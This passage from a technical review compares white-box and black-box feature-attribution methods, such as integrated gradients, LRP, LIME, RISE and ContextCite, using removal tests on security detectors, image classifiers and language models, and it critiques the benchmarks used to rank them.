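Warnecke and colleagues conclude that explaining a surrogate is better than using a black-box method on the original. They base this on the overlap of the feature lists, which is a biased test because LRP on a copy is likely to resemble LRP on the original more closely than LIME does, even if LRP's explanations are wrong. A fairer test would remove the surrogate's top features from inputs to the original detector. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover much of a white-box explanation through queries if the detector's owner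 allows enough of them and the outsider has suitable files to send.

### PDF malware and system logs

Later work on PDF malware also favoured integrated gradients over LIME. Bhusal and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the Mimicus data in 2023. To measure faithfulness, they calculated the correlation between each feature's score and the fall in the predicted probability when that feature changed. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Poster*, a short report on this research, list these results:

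| Method | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.777 |
| Gradient times input | 0.668 |
| LIME | 0.217 |
| Plain gradient | 0.105 |

Two white-box methods did best, and a third, the plain gradient, did worst. The plain gradient may have done badly because it can give a high score to a feature that is already zero, and removing such a feature changes nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects this, and it improved the results by far more than LIME's lead over the plain gradient.

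The same method can also highlight different features in similar detectors. For Mimicus+, integrated gradients ranked the JavaScript counts highest among the signs of malware. For the 2023 network, it ranked the positions of images in the file first, and neither JavaScript count was among its top ten. LIME, however, ranked a JavaScript count first for that network. Both results for integrated gradients could be right, because the two teams trained separate networks, which may have learned different signs of malware.

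The 2023 study also examined a network that detects anomalies in system logs. For one sequence of ten events, the plain gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT gave the first event the highest score. Integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion gave the highest score to a different type of event. Integrated gradients therefore agreed with the black-box methods rather than with the other gradient-based methods, but a single sequence is only anecdotal evidence.

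### Finding vulnerable lines of code

LIME did better on detectors of vulnerable code. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran five explanation methods on the same three detectors, including VulDeePecker. They used artificial test programs from the SARD collection and real code with known vulnerabilities from the Fan dataset. They altered the seven highest-scored tokens and measured how far the predicted probability of a vulnerability fell, so a larger drop is better.

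| Method | TokenLSTM, SARD | SySeVR, SARD | VulDeePecker, SARD | TokenLSTM, Fan | SySeVR, Fan | VulDeePecker, Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| LRP | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
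| Random tokens | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

LIME came first or tied for first in five of the six columns, and LRP was only slightly ahead in the other. This agrees with LIME's strong result on VulDeePecker in the earlier study and makes that result less likely to be a fluke. Since every method explained the same detectors, it is also direct evidence against a general ranking of white-box and black-box methods. But Cheng and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients, which had been the best white-box method on VulDeePecker.

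None of the methods was good at finding the vulnerability itself. On the SARD programs, the seven tokens that SHAP scored highest for VulDeePecker covered 28% of the tokens in the lines that a repair would change. LIME, LRP and gradient times input each covered 23%. Random choice covered 18%, and a perfect choice would have covered 83%. DeepLIFT did worse than random choice, at 11%.

Much of this may be due to the detectors. When Cheng and colleagues repaired vulnerable programs by hand, the detectors still classified a large share of them as vulnerable. A detector that doesn't respond to the repair is probably relying on something other than the faulty line, and a precise explanation would highlight that instead. How well an explanation locates the vulnerability is therefore a poor measure of its precision for these detectors.

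Cheng and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and three other methods on detectors that represent code as a graph. Grad-CAM was the best of the five at finding the lines that trigger a vulnerability, but altering the parts of the code it scored highest lowered the detectors' predictions less than altering those DeepLIFT scored highest. Altering DeepLIFT's top-scored parts had the largest effect of any method on two of the four graph detectors, although DeepLIFT was the weakest method on token sequences. They ran no black-box methods on these detectors, so the results can't be used to compare white-box methods with black-box ones.

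### Network intrusions

Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, applied the same six criteria to neural networks that detect attacks in internet traffic. They tested DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP on three datasets with 29 to 78 features. They conclude that white-box methods are "slightly superior" to SHAP and LIME on five criteria but worse on stability.

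The evidence for this conclusion is weak because the two groups of methods explained different models. The figures for SHAP and LIME come from an earlier paper by the same researchers, which used the same datasets but seven types of model, including random forests and support vector machines, so differences in the results may come from the model as much as from the explanation method. On the CICIDS-2017 dataset, the best removal result came from SHAP with a support vector machine, a model that the white-box methods in the study can't explain.

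The removal test also differed from the one on malware detectors. Arreche and Abdallah ranked the features over many samples, then retrained the network without the highest-ranked ones. A retrained network can switch to other features that carry the same information, so its accuracy may stay high even if the original network relied heavily on the removed ones. On CICIDS-2017, accuracy stayed the same or rose after LRP's top features were removed. Arreche and Abdallah suggest that hidden relationships among the features may be the reason. This result is better evidence about redundancy in the data than about LRP's precision.

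In another test, Arreche and Abdallah changed the top two features of each input in small steps and counted the explanation as valid if the predicted class changed. On the NSL-KDD dataset, the share of valid explanations ranged from 3% to 46%, depending on the method and the type of traffic. They changed only two features because the software for LRP and integrated gradients kept running out of memory. The earlier tests of SHAP and LIME had changed up to five, which makes the class more likely to change.

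The choice of software can greatly affect how long a method takes. In their tests, DeepLIFT took 22 minutes to explain 10,000 samples from CICIDS-2017, while LRP and integrated gradients each took less than a second. The researchers ran DeepLIFT through SHAP's software, as DeepSHAP, which needs more computation.

### Dependent features and self-explaining detectors

Two papers from 2026 examine problems that a comparison of white-box and black-box methods can miss. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) studies features that depend on each other. For example, malware authors often compress or encrypt a program to hide its contents, which changes many of its measurable properties at once. SHAP's original definition accounts for such dependence, so it gives some of the credit to features that the detector doesn't use.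 If m features all reveal the same change and the detector uses only one of them, each gets 1/m of the credit.

Mohseni and colleagues confirmed this on a large collection of Windows programs. When they added redundant features without changing the detectors, credit moved away from the features the detectors used, at close to the predicted rate. They also proved that, for the same detector, an unused feature's score can be positive in one collection of files and negative in another. Their detectors were ensembles of decision trees, but the proofs don't depend on the type of model.

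The more common version of SHAP avoids this by treating features as independent, but it then queries the detector on feature combinations that no real program would have. White-box methods have the same problem. As integrated gradients moves from a baseline of zero to the app's actual features, it gives yes/no features values such as 0.5, which no app can have. The removal tests have a similar weakness, since setting an Android app's top features to zero may produce an input that matches no working app.

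*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) builds the explanation into the detector instead of explaining a finished one. The network, XSEC, learns a set of masks that each select a few features, and compares each selection with a typical pattern for a class. The similarities determine the prediction. To explain it, XSEC adds up the masks with the highest similarities for the predicted class, weighted by similarity. XSEC averaged 97.33% accuracy on five security tasks, gave the same explanation on every run, and produced explanations 3 to 10 times as fast as the methods in the comparison.

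XSEC can't explain a detector that is already in use, because the explanation depends on how the network was built. It also doesn't guarantee precise scores. An ordinary neural network processes the selected features before the comparison, and the comparison gives every feature in a mask the same credit, even if that network ignores some of them.

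## Removal tests on image classifiers

White-box methods don't consistently beat black-box methods in removal tests on photographs. On ResNet-50, the black-box method RISE beats integrated gradients when the test removes pixels until nothing is left, but loses to it when the test removes one patch at a time. Some recent methods score higher than both by searching for the removal order with the best test score, but their maps aren't necessarily more faithful.

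### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored pixels first, together with RISE. They also introduced an insertion test, which starts from the baseline image and adds the photograph's pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the scores for an image of N pixels as averages:

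deletion = (1/N) × Σₖ f(photograph without its top k pixels)

insertion = (1/N) × Σₖ f(baseline image with the top k pixels added)

where k runs from 1 to N. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Only the order of the pixels counts, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 do exactly as well as 0.51 and 0.49.

Redundant features are a problem for both tests. For the two-neuron network f at (1, 1), removing either feature leaves the output at 1. We can add a third feature, x₃, which the network ignores, and use a baseline of zero for all three.

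| Order, highest score first | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

The insertion test gives the maximum score to a map that ranks the ignored feature above x₂. The deletion test penalises that map, but no more than it penalises a map that ranks the ignored feature first.

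### Unfamiliar pictures

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the class probability may fall even if the network still has the information it needs.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how strange an altered image was to the network by the distance between its internal representation and the nearest representation of an ordinary image. Images far from the normal range contributed 80% of the insertion score, while images that were still fairly normal contributed 80% of the deletion score. Insertion rankings changed less than deletion rankings when the baseline varied, but the researchers don't take this as a sign of reliability. The insertion test starts from a picture that contains only the baseline, so it favours maps that quickly make the picture look normal again.

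A baseline also has to remove information, which conflicts with keeping the image realistic. Among the baselines Picard and colleagues tested, those that removed more information produced stranger images. With most of the baselines, the network still confidently predicted a class for an image containing only the baseline. The researchers propose generating an image for which all activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. This improves the trade-off, but making the image requires white-box access.

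### How the baseline changes the ranking

Picard and colleagues also ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using one ResNet-50 and over 2,000 photographs. They replaced the deleted pixels with random noise, a single value, local averages, shuffled pixels or versions of the image that kept only some of its spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement, known as the baseline, that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the baseline. The rankings were similarly unstable on a vision transformer.

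Even for a linear model, which explanation method ranks features better can depend on how the test changes them. For F = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3, so x₂ should rank first. Gradient times input gives this order, with scores of 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. But if the test adds equally strong noise to each feature instead, x₁ has twice the effect of x₂, and the plain gradient, with scores of 2 and 1, gives the better order.

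Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this, which matches the split Han and colleagues found in their life expectancy experiment. For linear models, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion scores when the baseline is zero. With added uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best possible scores. The first group again mixes white-box and black-box methods.

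### Retraining and leaking masks

ROAR (remove and retrain), a test from 2019, avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images by training a new one on images altered in the same way. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scored pixels, trains the new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The tester repeats this for increasing shares of the pixels, and a faster fall in accuracy indicates a better map.

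However, the test then measures a retrained network instead of the one the maps explain, and the retrained network can switch to redundant features, as in the intrusion detection tests. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) point out in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that each attribution method also has its own retrained networks, which makes the comparison less fair.

The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. If the maps for "ball" mark the whole ball, ROAR cuts a round hole in every picture of a ball, and the new network can learn that round holes mean "ball". Accuracy then stays high because the map was good, but high accuracy gives the map a worse ROAR score.

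Information theory gives a way to measure the leak. For a class C and a mask M, it is

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M|C)

where H(M) is the uncertainty about the mask and H(M|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and the mask always hides the left half of a cat picture and the right half of a dog picture. Then H(M) is 1 bit and H(M|C) is 0. The mask leaks 1 bit, which is enough to identify the class without looking at a single remaining pixel.

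### One missing patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing the masks at random. They divide each photograph into 16 patches and fine-tune the network on ImageNet, setting one random patch to zero in half of the training images. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the class, so the mask reveals nothing about the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method.

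The test then has three steps:

1. Remove each patch in turn and record how far the logit falls.
2. Add up the attribution scores within each patch.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The in-domain single-deletion score is the average over the ImageNet evaluation images. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9% on intact images and from 41.9% to 54.0% on images missing the patch that mattered most, so the network had adapted to missing patches. Its predictions stayed much closer to those of the original ResNet-50 than to those of a different network, but it still differs slightly from the network that people use.

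Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods, including variants and two networks with built-in explanations. The table gives results for ResNet-50, including two tests on the original network. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Method | One patch, fine-tuned network | One patch, original network | Step-by-step deletion, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, uniform random baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
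| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |

RISE does much better than integrated gradients in step-by-step deletion but worse in both single-patch tests. Most of this reversal therefore comes from removing one patch instead of many. With a zero baseline, fine-tuning widened the gap from 0.016 to 0.065, mainly by lowering RISE's score. Grad-CAM's score fell even more, so some of its lead on the original network may have come from how that network responds to unfamiliar images.

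This is modest evidence for white-box methods. RISE was the only black-box method in the comparison, and switching it from a black baseline to a uniform random one halved its score to 0.065. That change is as large as the gap between RISE and integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

The correct ranking in this test is also a black-box explanation, since anyone can compute it with 17 queries, one for the intact photograph and one for each missing patch. Occlusion with the same patches would score a perfect 1, so the test measures how well a method reproduces occlusion on a coarse grid. Like occlusion, it misses redundant features, such as those of f at (1, 1). Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore combinations of patches, but argue that any usable explanation has to simplify the model.

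Their ranking was much less sensitive to the baseline than the deletion rankings of Picard and colleagues. When they fine-tuned and tested with random or blurred patches instead of zeros, the rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original. Fine-tuning may help because it makes the network familiar with whichever baseline the test uses. The grid mattered more for the scores themselves. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, which indicates almost no relationship.

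### Signed or absolute scores

Many researchers drop the signs of the scores before a removal test because earlier work found that absolute values did better. Hesse and colleagues found the same in step-by-step deletion, where integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored 0.162 with signs and 0.264 without. In their own test, the method did better with signs, scoring 0.196 compared with 0.111 without.

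They suspect this depends on how much of the picture is missing. A map is computed from the original photograph, but step-by-step deletion soon applies it to a picture missing most of its pixels. When they recomputed the map after every step, signed integrated gradients did better than the absolute version in that test too. Signs seem to matter more for small changes to the picture and magnitudes for large ones. Gradient times input was an exception, since absolute values raised its in-domain score from 0.070 to 0.103.

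The choice of network made a larger difference than any of this. BagNet-33, which bases its prediction on small image regions, scored 0.797 with its built-in explanation, three times the score of the best method on ResNet-50. BagNet-33 was a less accurate classifier than ResNet-50, at 68.4% after fine-tuning. On a vision transformer, a version of LRP tied for first with integrated gradients.

### RISE on four networks

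*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compared attribution methods on four networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each method's score was its insertion score minus its deletion score, so a higher score is better.

| Network | RISE | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.568 | 0.397 | 0.484 |
| VGG16 | 0.532 | 0.313 | 0.502 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.321 |
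| Vision transformer | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.254 |

RISE won clearly on the two older convolutional networks and lost on the two newer ones. Møller and colleagues suggest that its smooth masks suit the older designs but not networks that cut the image into patches. RISE took 12.8 seconds per image on average, compared with 0.09 for integrated gradients.

Even the ConvNeXt result depends on the baseline. The main table follows the common convention of using zeros for deletion and a blurred photograph for insertion. When Møller and colleagues used the same baseline in both tests, RISE beat integrated gradients on ConvNeXt with zeros (0.267 against 0.191), blur (0.198 against 0.160) and noise (0.266 against 0.138). They describe the ranking as stable, and it does hold across these three settings, but it differs in the main table.

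### GEEX: integrated gradients from queries alone

Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, built a black-box version of integrated gradients called GEEX. It picks random points on the line from the baseline x′ to the input x, adds random noise ε to each and queries the model there. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of f(noisy point) × εᵢ / σ²

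The average converges to the average slope along the line for a version of the model blurred by the noise. This follows from Stein's lemma, which also links SmoothGrad to C-LIME. GEEX therefore converges to the integrated gradients of the blurred model. For f at (1, 1) with σ = 0.3 and a baseline of zero, each feature would score about 0.42 instead of 0.5.

Cai and Wunder gave every black-box method 5,000 queries per image. Their deletion measure is the average share of the class probability that the network loses as pixels are deleted, so higher is better. The table shows the results with deleted pixels set to the baseline's values.

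| Data and network | GEEX | Integrated gradients | RISE | LIME | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.884 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small network | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| ImageNet photographs, Inception V3 | 0.795 | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.378 |

GEEX narrowly beat integrated gradients on images of 784 pixels but trailed it by 0.085 on photographs of about 89,000 pixels. The gap on photographs was only 0.010 when random values replaced the deleted pixels. Cai and Wunder attribute GEEX's narrow wins to a smoother approximation of the integral, so integrated gradients might catch up if it used more steps. On photographs, GEEX's score approached that of integrated gradients as the number of queries grew, as one would expect if gradient access mainly saves queries.

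The results also count against a general ranking of methods by whether they are white-box or black-box. SmoothGrad, a white-box method, did worse than RISE, a black-box method, in every setting. On photographs with the baseline replacement, SmoothGrad did slightly worse than deleting pixels at random, which scored 0.400.

### Methods tuned to the test

If a good map is one that scores well on a removal test, the most direct approach is to search for the map with the best score. A black-box greedy search does this separately for each photograph, adding image regions one at a time. Gu and colleagues build on this search with TRACE, which first looks for a good set of eight regions to start from.

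Two other methods train a second network to produce the maps. Ra-NEM, by Møller and colleagues, learns from insertion and deletion results on 10,000 photographs and uses the explained network's activations. AHA, by Schinagl and colleagues, replaces the sorting of pixels with a smooth approximation, so it can compute how a small change to the map would affect the deletion and insertion scores. Both need gradients during training, so their results are not evidence against white-box access.

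| Method | Network | Measure | Masked images needed | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE with greedy search | ResNet-101 | Insertion, higher is better | About 3,730 per photograph | 0.848 | Greedy search alone 0.841 |
| Ra-NEM | ResNet-50 | Insertion minus deletion, higher is better | About 600,000 in training | 0.607 | RISE 0.568, integrated gradients 0.397 |
| AHA | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Deletion, lower is better | Roughly 40 million in training | 0.138 | Integrated gradients 0.186 |

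Tuning a method for a measure doesn't guarantee that it will outscore other methods on that measure. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE on ResNet-50 was not statistically significant, and on VGG16 it scored 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. Ra-NEM predicts a map without testing the photograph it is explaining, and Møller and colleagues found that it sometimes focuses on the wrong area.

A perfect score wouldn't show that the map is faithful either. Suppose a greedy search ranks the three features of the extended example by insertion. It picks x₁ first, which brings the output to 1. Neither remaining feature can raise the output further, so the search may rank x₃, which the network ignores, above x₂, which it uses. That order gets the best possible insertion score even though it misdescribes the network.

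In the experiments, too, a method can do better on one measure and worse on another. TRACE improved the insertion score on ResNet-101 by 0.007 but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. MDA, an earlier method that searches for the best deletion and insertion scores on each image, beat integrated gradients on both in a comparison by Schinagl and colleagues. But when they used the maps to dim the unimportant parts of each photograph, the network's confidence fell by 48.7% with MDA and 22.9% with integrated gradients. Dimming depends on the size of the importance scores in the map, while deletion and insertion depend only on their order.

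AHA also did better than integrated gradients on the dimming test, with a drop of 15.9%, so its gains extend beyond the measures it was trained on. Its designers warn that a method tuned pixel by pixel could learn to exploit weaknesses of the network, so they trained AHA on larger regions and kept changing the grid. They still describe deletion and insertion as proxies for the quality of an explanation.

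Some gains credited to tuning may have other causes. DiffIG, a variant of integrated gradients, steers its paths with a predictor of its own test score. Kavak and Wachinger point out that it kept 96% to 99% of its best score without the steering, and they attribute that score to averaging over many paths instead.

A map can also do well on the deletion test without explaining the prediction. In Kavak and Wachinger's experiments, guided backpropagation had an average deletion score of 0.171 on ResNet-50, which was better than the average across both of their networks for integrated gradients with a black baseline. Yet guided backpropagation produced almost the same map whichever class they asked about, with a similarity of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical. Such a map may mark the object the network relies on, but it can't show why the network predicted one class rather than another.

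## Removal tests on language models

Removal tests on language models don't clearly favour white-box or black-box methods. ContextCite, a black-box method, beats plain gradients at finding the sentences a model relied on, and AttnLRP beats other white-box methods at finding the words. But the studies that introduced ContextCite and AttnLRP didn't compare the two. Some of the best results come from methods that use a model's internal activations and learn how to weight them from removal experiments.

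### What an attribution for text explains

A language model generates one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An attribution scores how much each part of the prompt, called a source, raised that probability. Sources can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. To explain one sentence of a response, the user treats the earlier sentences as part of the input.

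A source can contribute to a statement without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence in an article and gives a wrong answer, a good attribution highlights the misread sentence. *ContextCite* (2024) calls this contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports the statement.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a prompt sentence may affect the answer only through that reasoning, so an attribution for the answer alone can miss it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the intermediate steps, using either removal or gradients for each step. In one of its examples, direct attribution missed one of the two prompt sentences needed for the answer, while the graph identified both.

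### Long prompts and noisy gradients

Leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to text, needs one forward pass per source, such as a sentence. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872. Scoring single tokens instead of sentences takes far more passes. Achtibat and colleagues left KernelSHAP out of their tests on large language models because it needs too much computation. The memory-saving form of LRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the prompt is. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few passes are needed to estimate every leave-one-out score with a guaranteed accuracy, assuming that the model is stable.

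Gradients also take little compute, but they are noisy. As a network gets deeper, its gradients at neighbouring points can become almost unrelated, an effect known as gradient shattering. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces outputs back to texts in long prompts, also attributes the poor results of gradients to noise. Gradients also describe the effect of a tiny change to a word's internal representation, which no real prompt could make because a prompt either contains a word or doesn't.

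### ContextCite

ContextCite applies LIME's approach to the sentences in a model's context. It deletes a random subset of them, half on average, records the probability of the original response, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then fits a linear surrogate to the log-odds of the response, ln(p/(1 − p)), using lasso to set most coefficients to zero. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, 32 passes can be enough for an article of 98 sentences. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the probability of a fixed response, which the provider of a hosted model may not reveal.

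Two measures are common in this research. The top-k drop is

ln p(response | full prompt) − ln p(response | prompt without the k highest-scored sources)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the log-probability drops by ln 8, or about 2.1. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores instead of just the highest. The tester repeatedly deletes a random set of sources and adds up the scores of those that remain, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. An LDS of 1 means the sums rank all the altered prompts in the same order as the actual probabilities.

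Redundant sentences show why both measures are useful. Suppose two sentences in an article each state the answer, so the response stays likely unless both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score near zero. ContextCite deletes both in about a quarter of its runs, so it can score them higher. Leave-one-out always achieves the largest possible top-1 drop, but it can do badly when k is larger.

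The 2024 tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, Hotpot QA (42 sentences per prompt on average) and news articles to summarise (32 sentences). With only 32 passes, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention and the size of the gradient on both measures. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Gradient times input did worse than the size of the gradient.

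This is good evidence against plain gradients, but not against white-box methods in general, because the tests didn't include integrated gradients or LRP. The size of a gradient also has no sign, so a sentence that lowered the probability can rank as high as one that raised it. The LDS scores methods on how well they predict the effects of random deletions, which is what ContextCite's surrogate learns to do. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds that both measures track the likelihood of the original response, not whether the model still answers correctly.

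### Learning which attention heads to trust

A transformer computes attention weights anyway as it writes, so an attribution can reuse them cheaply. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and some are far more informative than others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn a coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, gives source i the score

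Σ θₗₕ × aₗₕ(i), summed over all layers l and heads h

where aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the source while the model writes the response, and θₗₕ is the coefficient. To learn the coefficients, AT2 hides random sets of tokens in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and adjusts θ until the scores predict the resulting probabilities as well as possible.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets, and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two more, using 400 examples from each dataset. On the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 beat average attention and gradient size, and performed about as well as a ContextCite-style surrogate fitted with many passes. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again performed poorly. Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as coefficients trained for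 the task.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, the same number as 2,000 ContextCite explanations with 32 passes each or 250 with 256 each. After that, each AT2 explanation takes less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 therefore saves computation for a developer who explains thousands of responses, but not for an auditor who explains only a handful.

AT2 combines white-box and black-box access. It takes attention weights from inside the model and sets their coefficients by changing the input and observing the output. Average attention uses the same internal information and can still fail badly, so AT2's improvement comes from calibrating that information against the effects of removing parts of the input.

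### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues tested stronger white-box methods on LLaMa 2-7b, using film reviews (IMDB) and next-word prediction on Wikipedia. They replaced tokens with a baseline, once starting with the highest-scored and once with the lowest-scored, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better, and a negative one means that removing the lowest-scored tokens first damaged the output more.

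| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |

AtMan, the only removal-based method here, suppresses tokens inside the model's attention layers, so it isn't a black-box method. AttnLRP's large lead over gradient times input suggests that its transformer-specific rules matter, since LRP without such rules is close to gradient times input.

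AttnLRP also did well on localisation. When two other models answered questions about a passage, the token AttnLRP scored highest was part of the correct answer in 96% of cases for Mixtral 8x7b and 94% for Flan-T5-XL. The figures for integrated gradients were 68% and 10%.

The study ran KernelSHAP on a vision transformer, where it scored 4.71, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP and 1.54 for integrated gradients. Only LRP with the gamma rule beat KernelSHAP. On that network, the choice of white-box method mattered more than having white-box access.

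AttnLRP's lead over the version with constant attention weights may not hold when only one token is removed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* reports that the constant-weight version did better in that case on BERT, a smaller language model.

### Measures that reward keeping more text

Some removal measures give a method a better result just because its scores are high on average. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this flaw in two measures that treat scores as probabilities. Soft-NS keeps a token with a score of 0.9 in 90% of random trials and measures how well the remaining text preserves the model's output. Soft-NC removes that token in 90% of trials and measures how much the output changes. A method with higher scores therefore keeps more text under Soft-NS and removes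 more under Soft-NC, which improves its result on both.

On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores beat every established method on Soft-NS:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing sets each token's internal representation to zero in turn.

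Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of the text. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.01 average 0.13, but with α = 0.5 they become 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. The tokens' ranking by score doesn't change. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

With this control, random scores fell to last place on Soft-NS for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Among the real methods, ReAGent, a black-box method, scored lowest, and the rest were within 0.02 of each other. On Soft-NC, random scores still beat at least two real methods on each model. They also beat integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-70B (0.377 to 0.366).

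Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC on all three models, but this result is weaker than it looks because Huang and Chan judged the method with the same measures they had used to choose its number of layers for each dataset and model. On one of the two smaller models, its lead also comes entirely from the BoolQ dataset. Without BoolQ, it averages 0.55, while attention and Value Zeroing average 0.57.

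The top-k drop and the LDS avoid this form of the flaw, because the top-k drop fixes the number of deleted sources and the LDS uses deletions that don't depend on the scores. However, a method that favours long sentences could still have an advantage on the top-k drop, since k long sentences contain more text than k short ones.

Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary deletion test on three classification datasets, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the predicted class changed. Here a higher score is better. The times are for one IMDb review on Llama.

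| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 45.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.276 | 0.302 | 0.31 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.95 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 | 6.45 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.233 | 17.5 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.238 | – |

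All the white-box methods beat ReAGent, which replaces words with suggestions from a second language model and measures the effect on the output. This is modest evidence that white-box access helps, because ReAGent was the only black-box method and ran with reduced settings to save time. Integrated gradients used only 16 steps, which may explain why it did only slightly better than random scores.

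### Internal features and actual interventions

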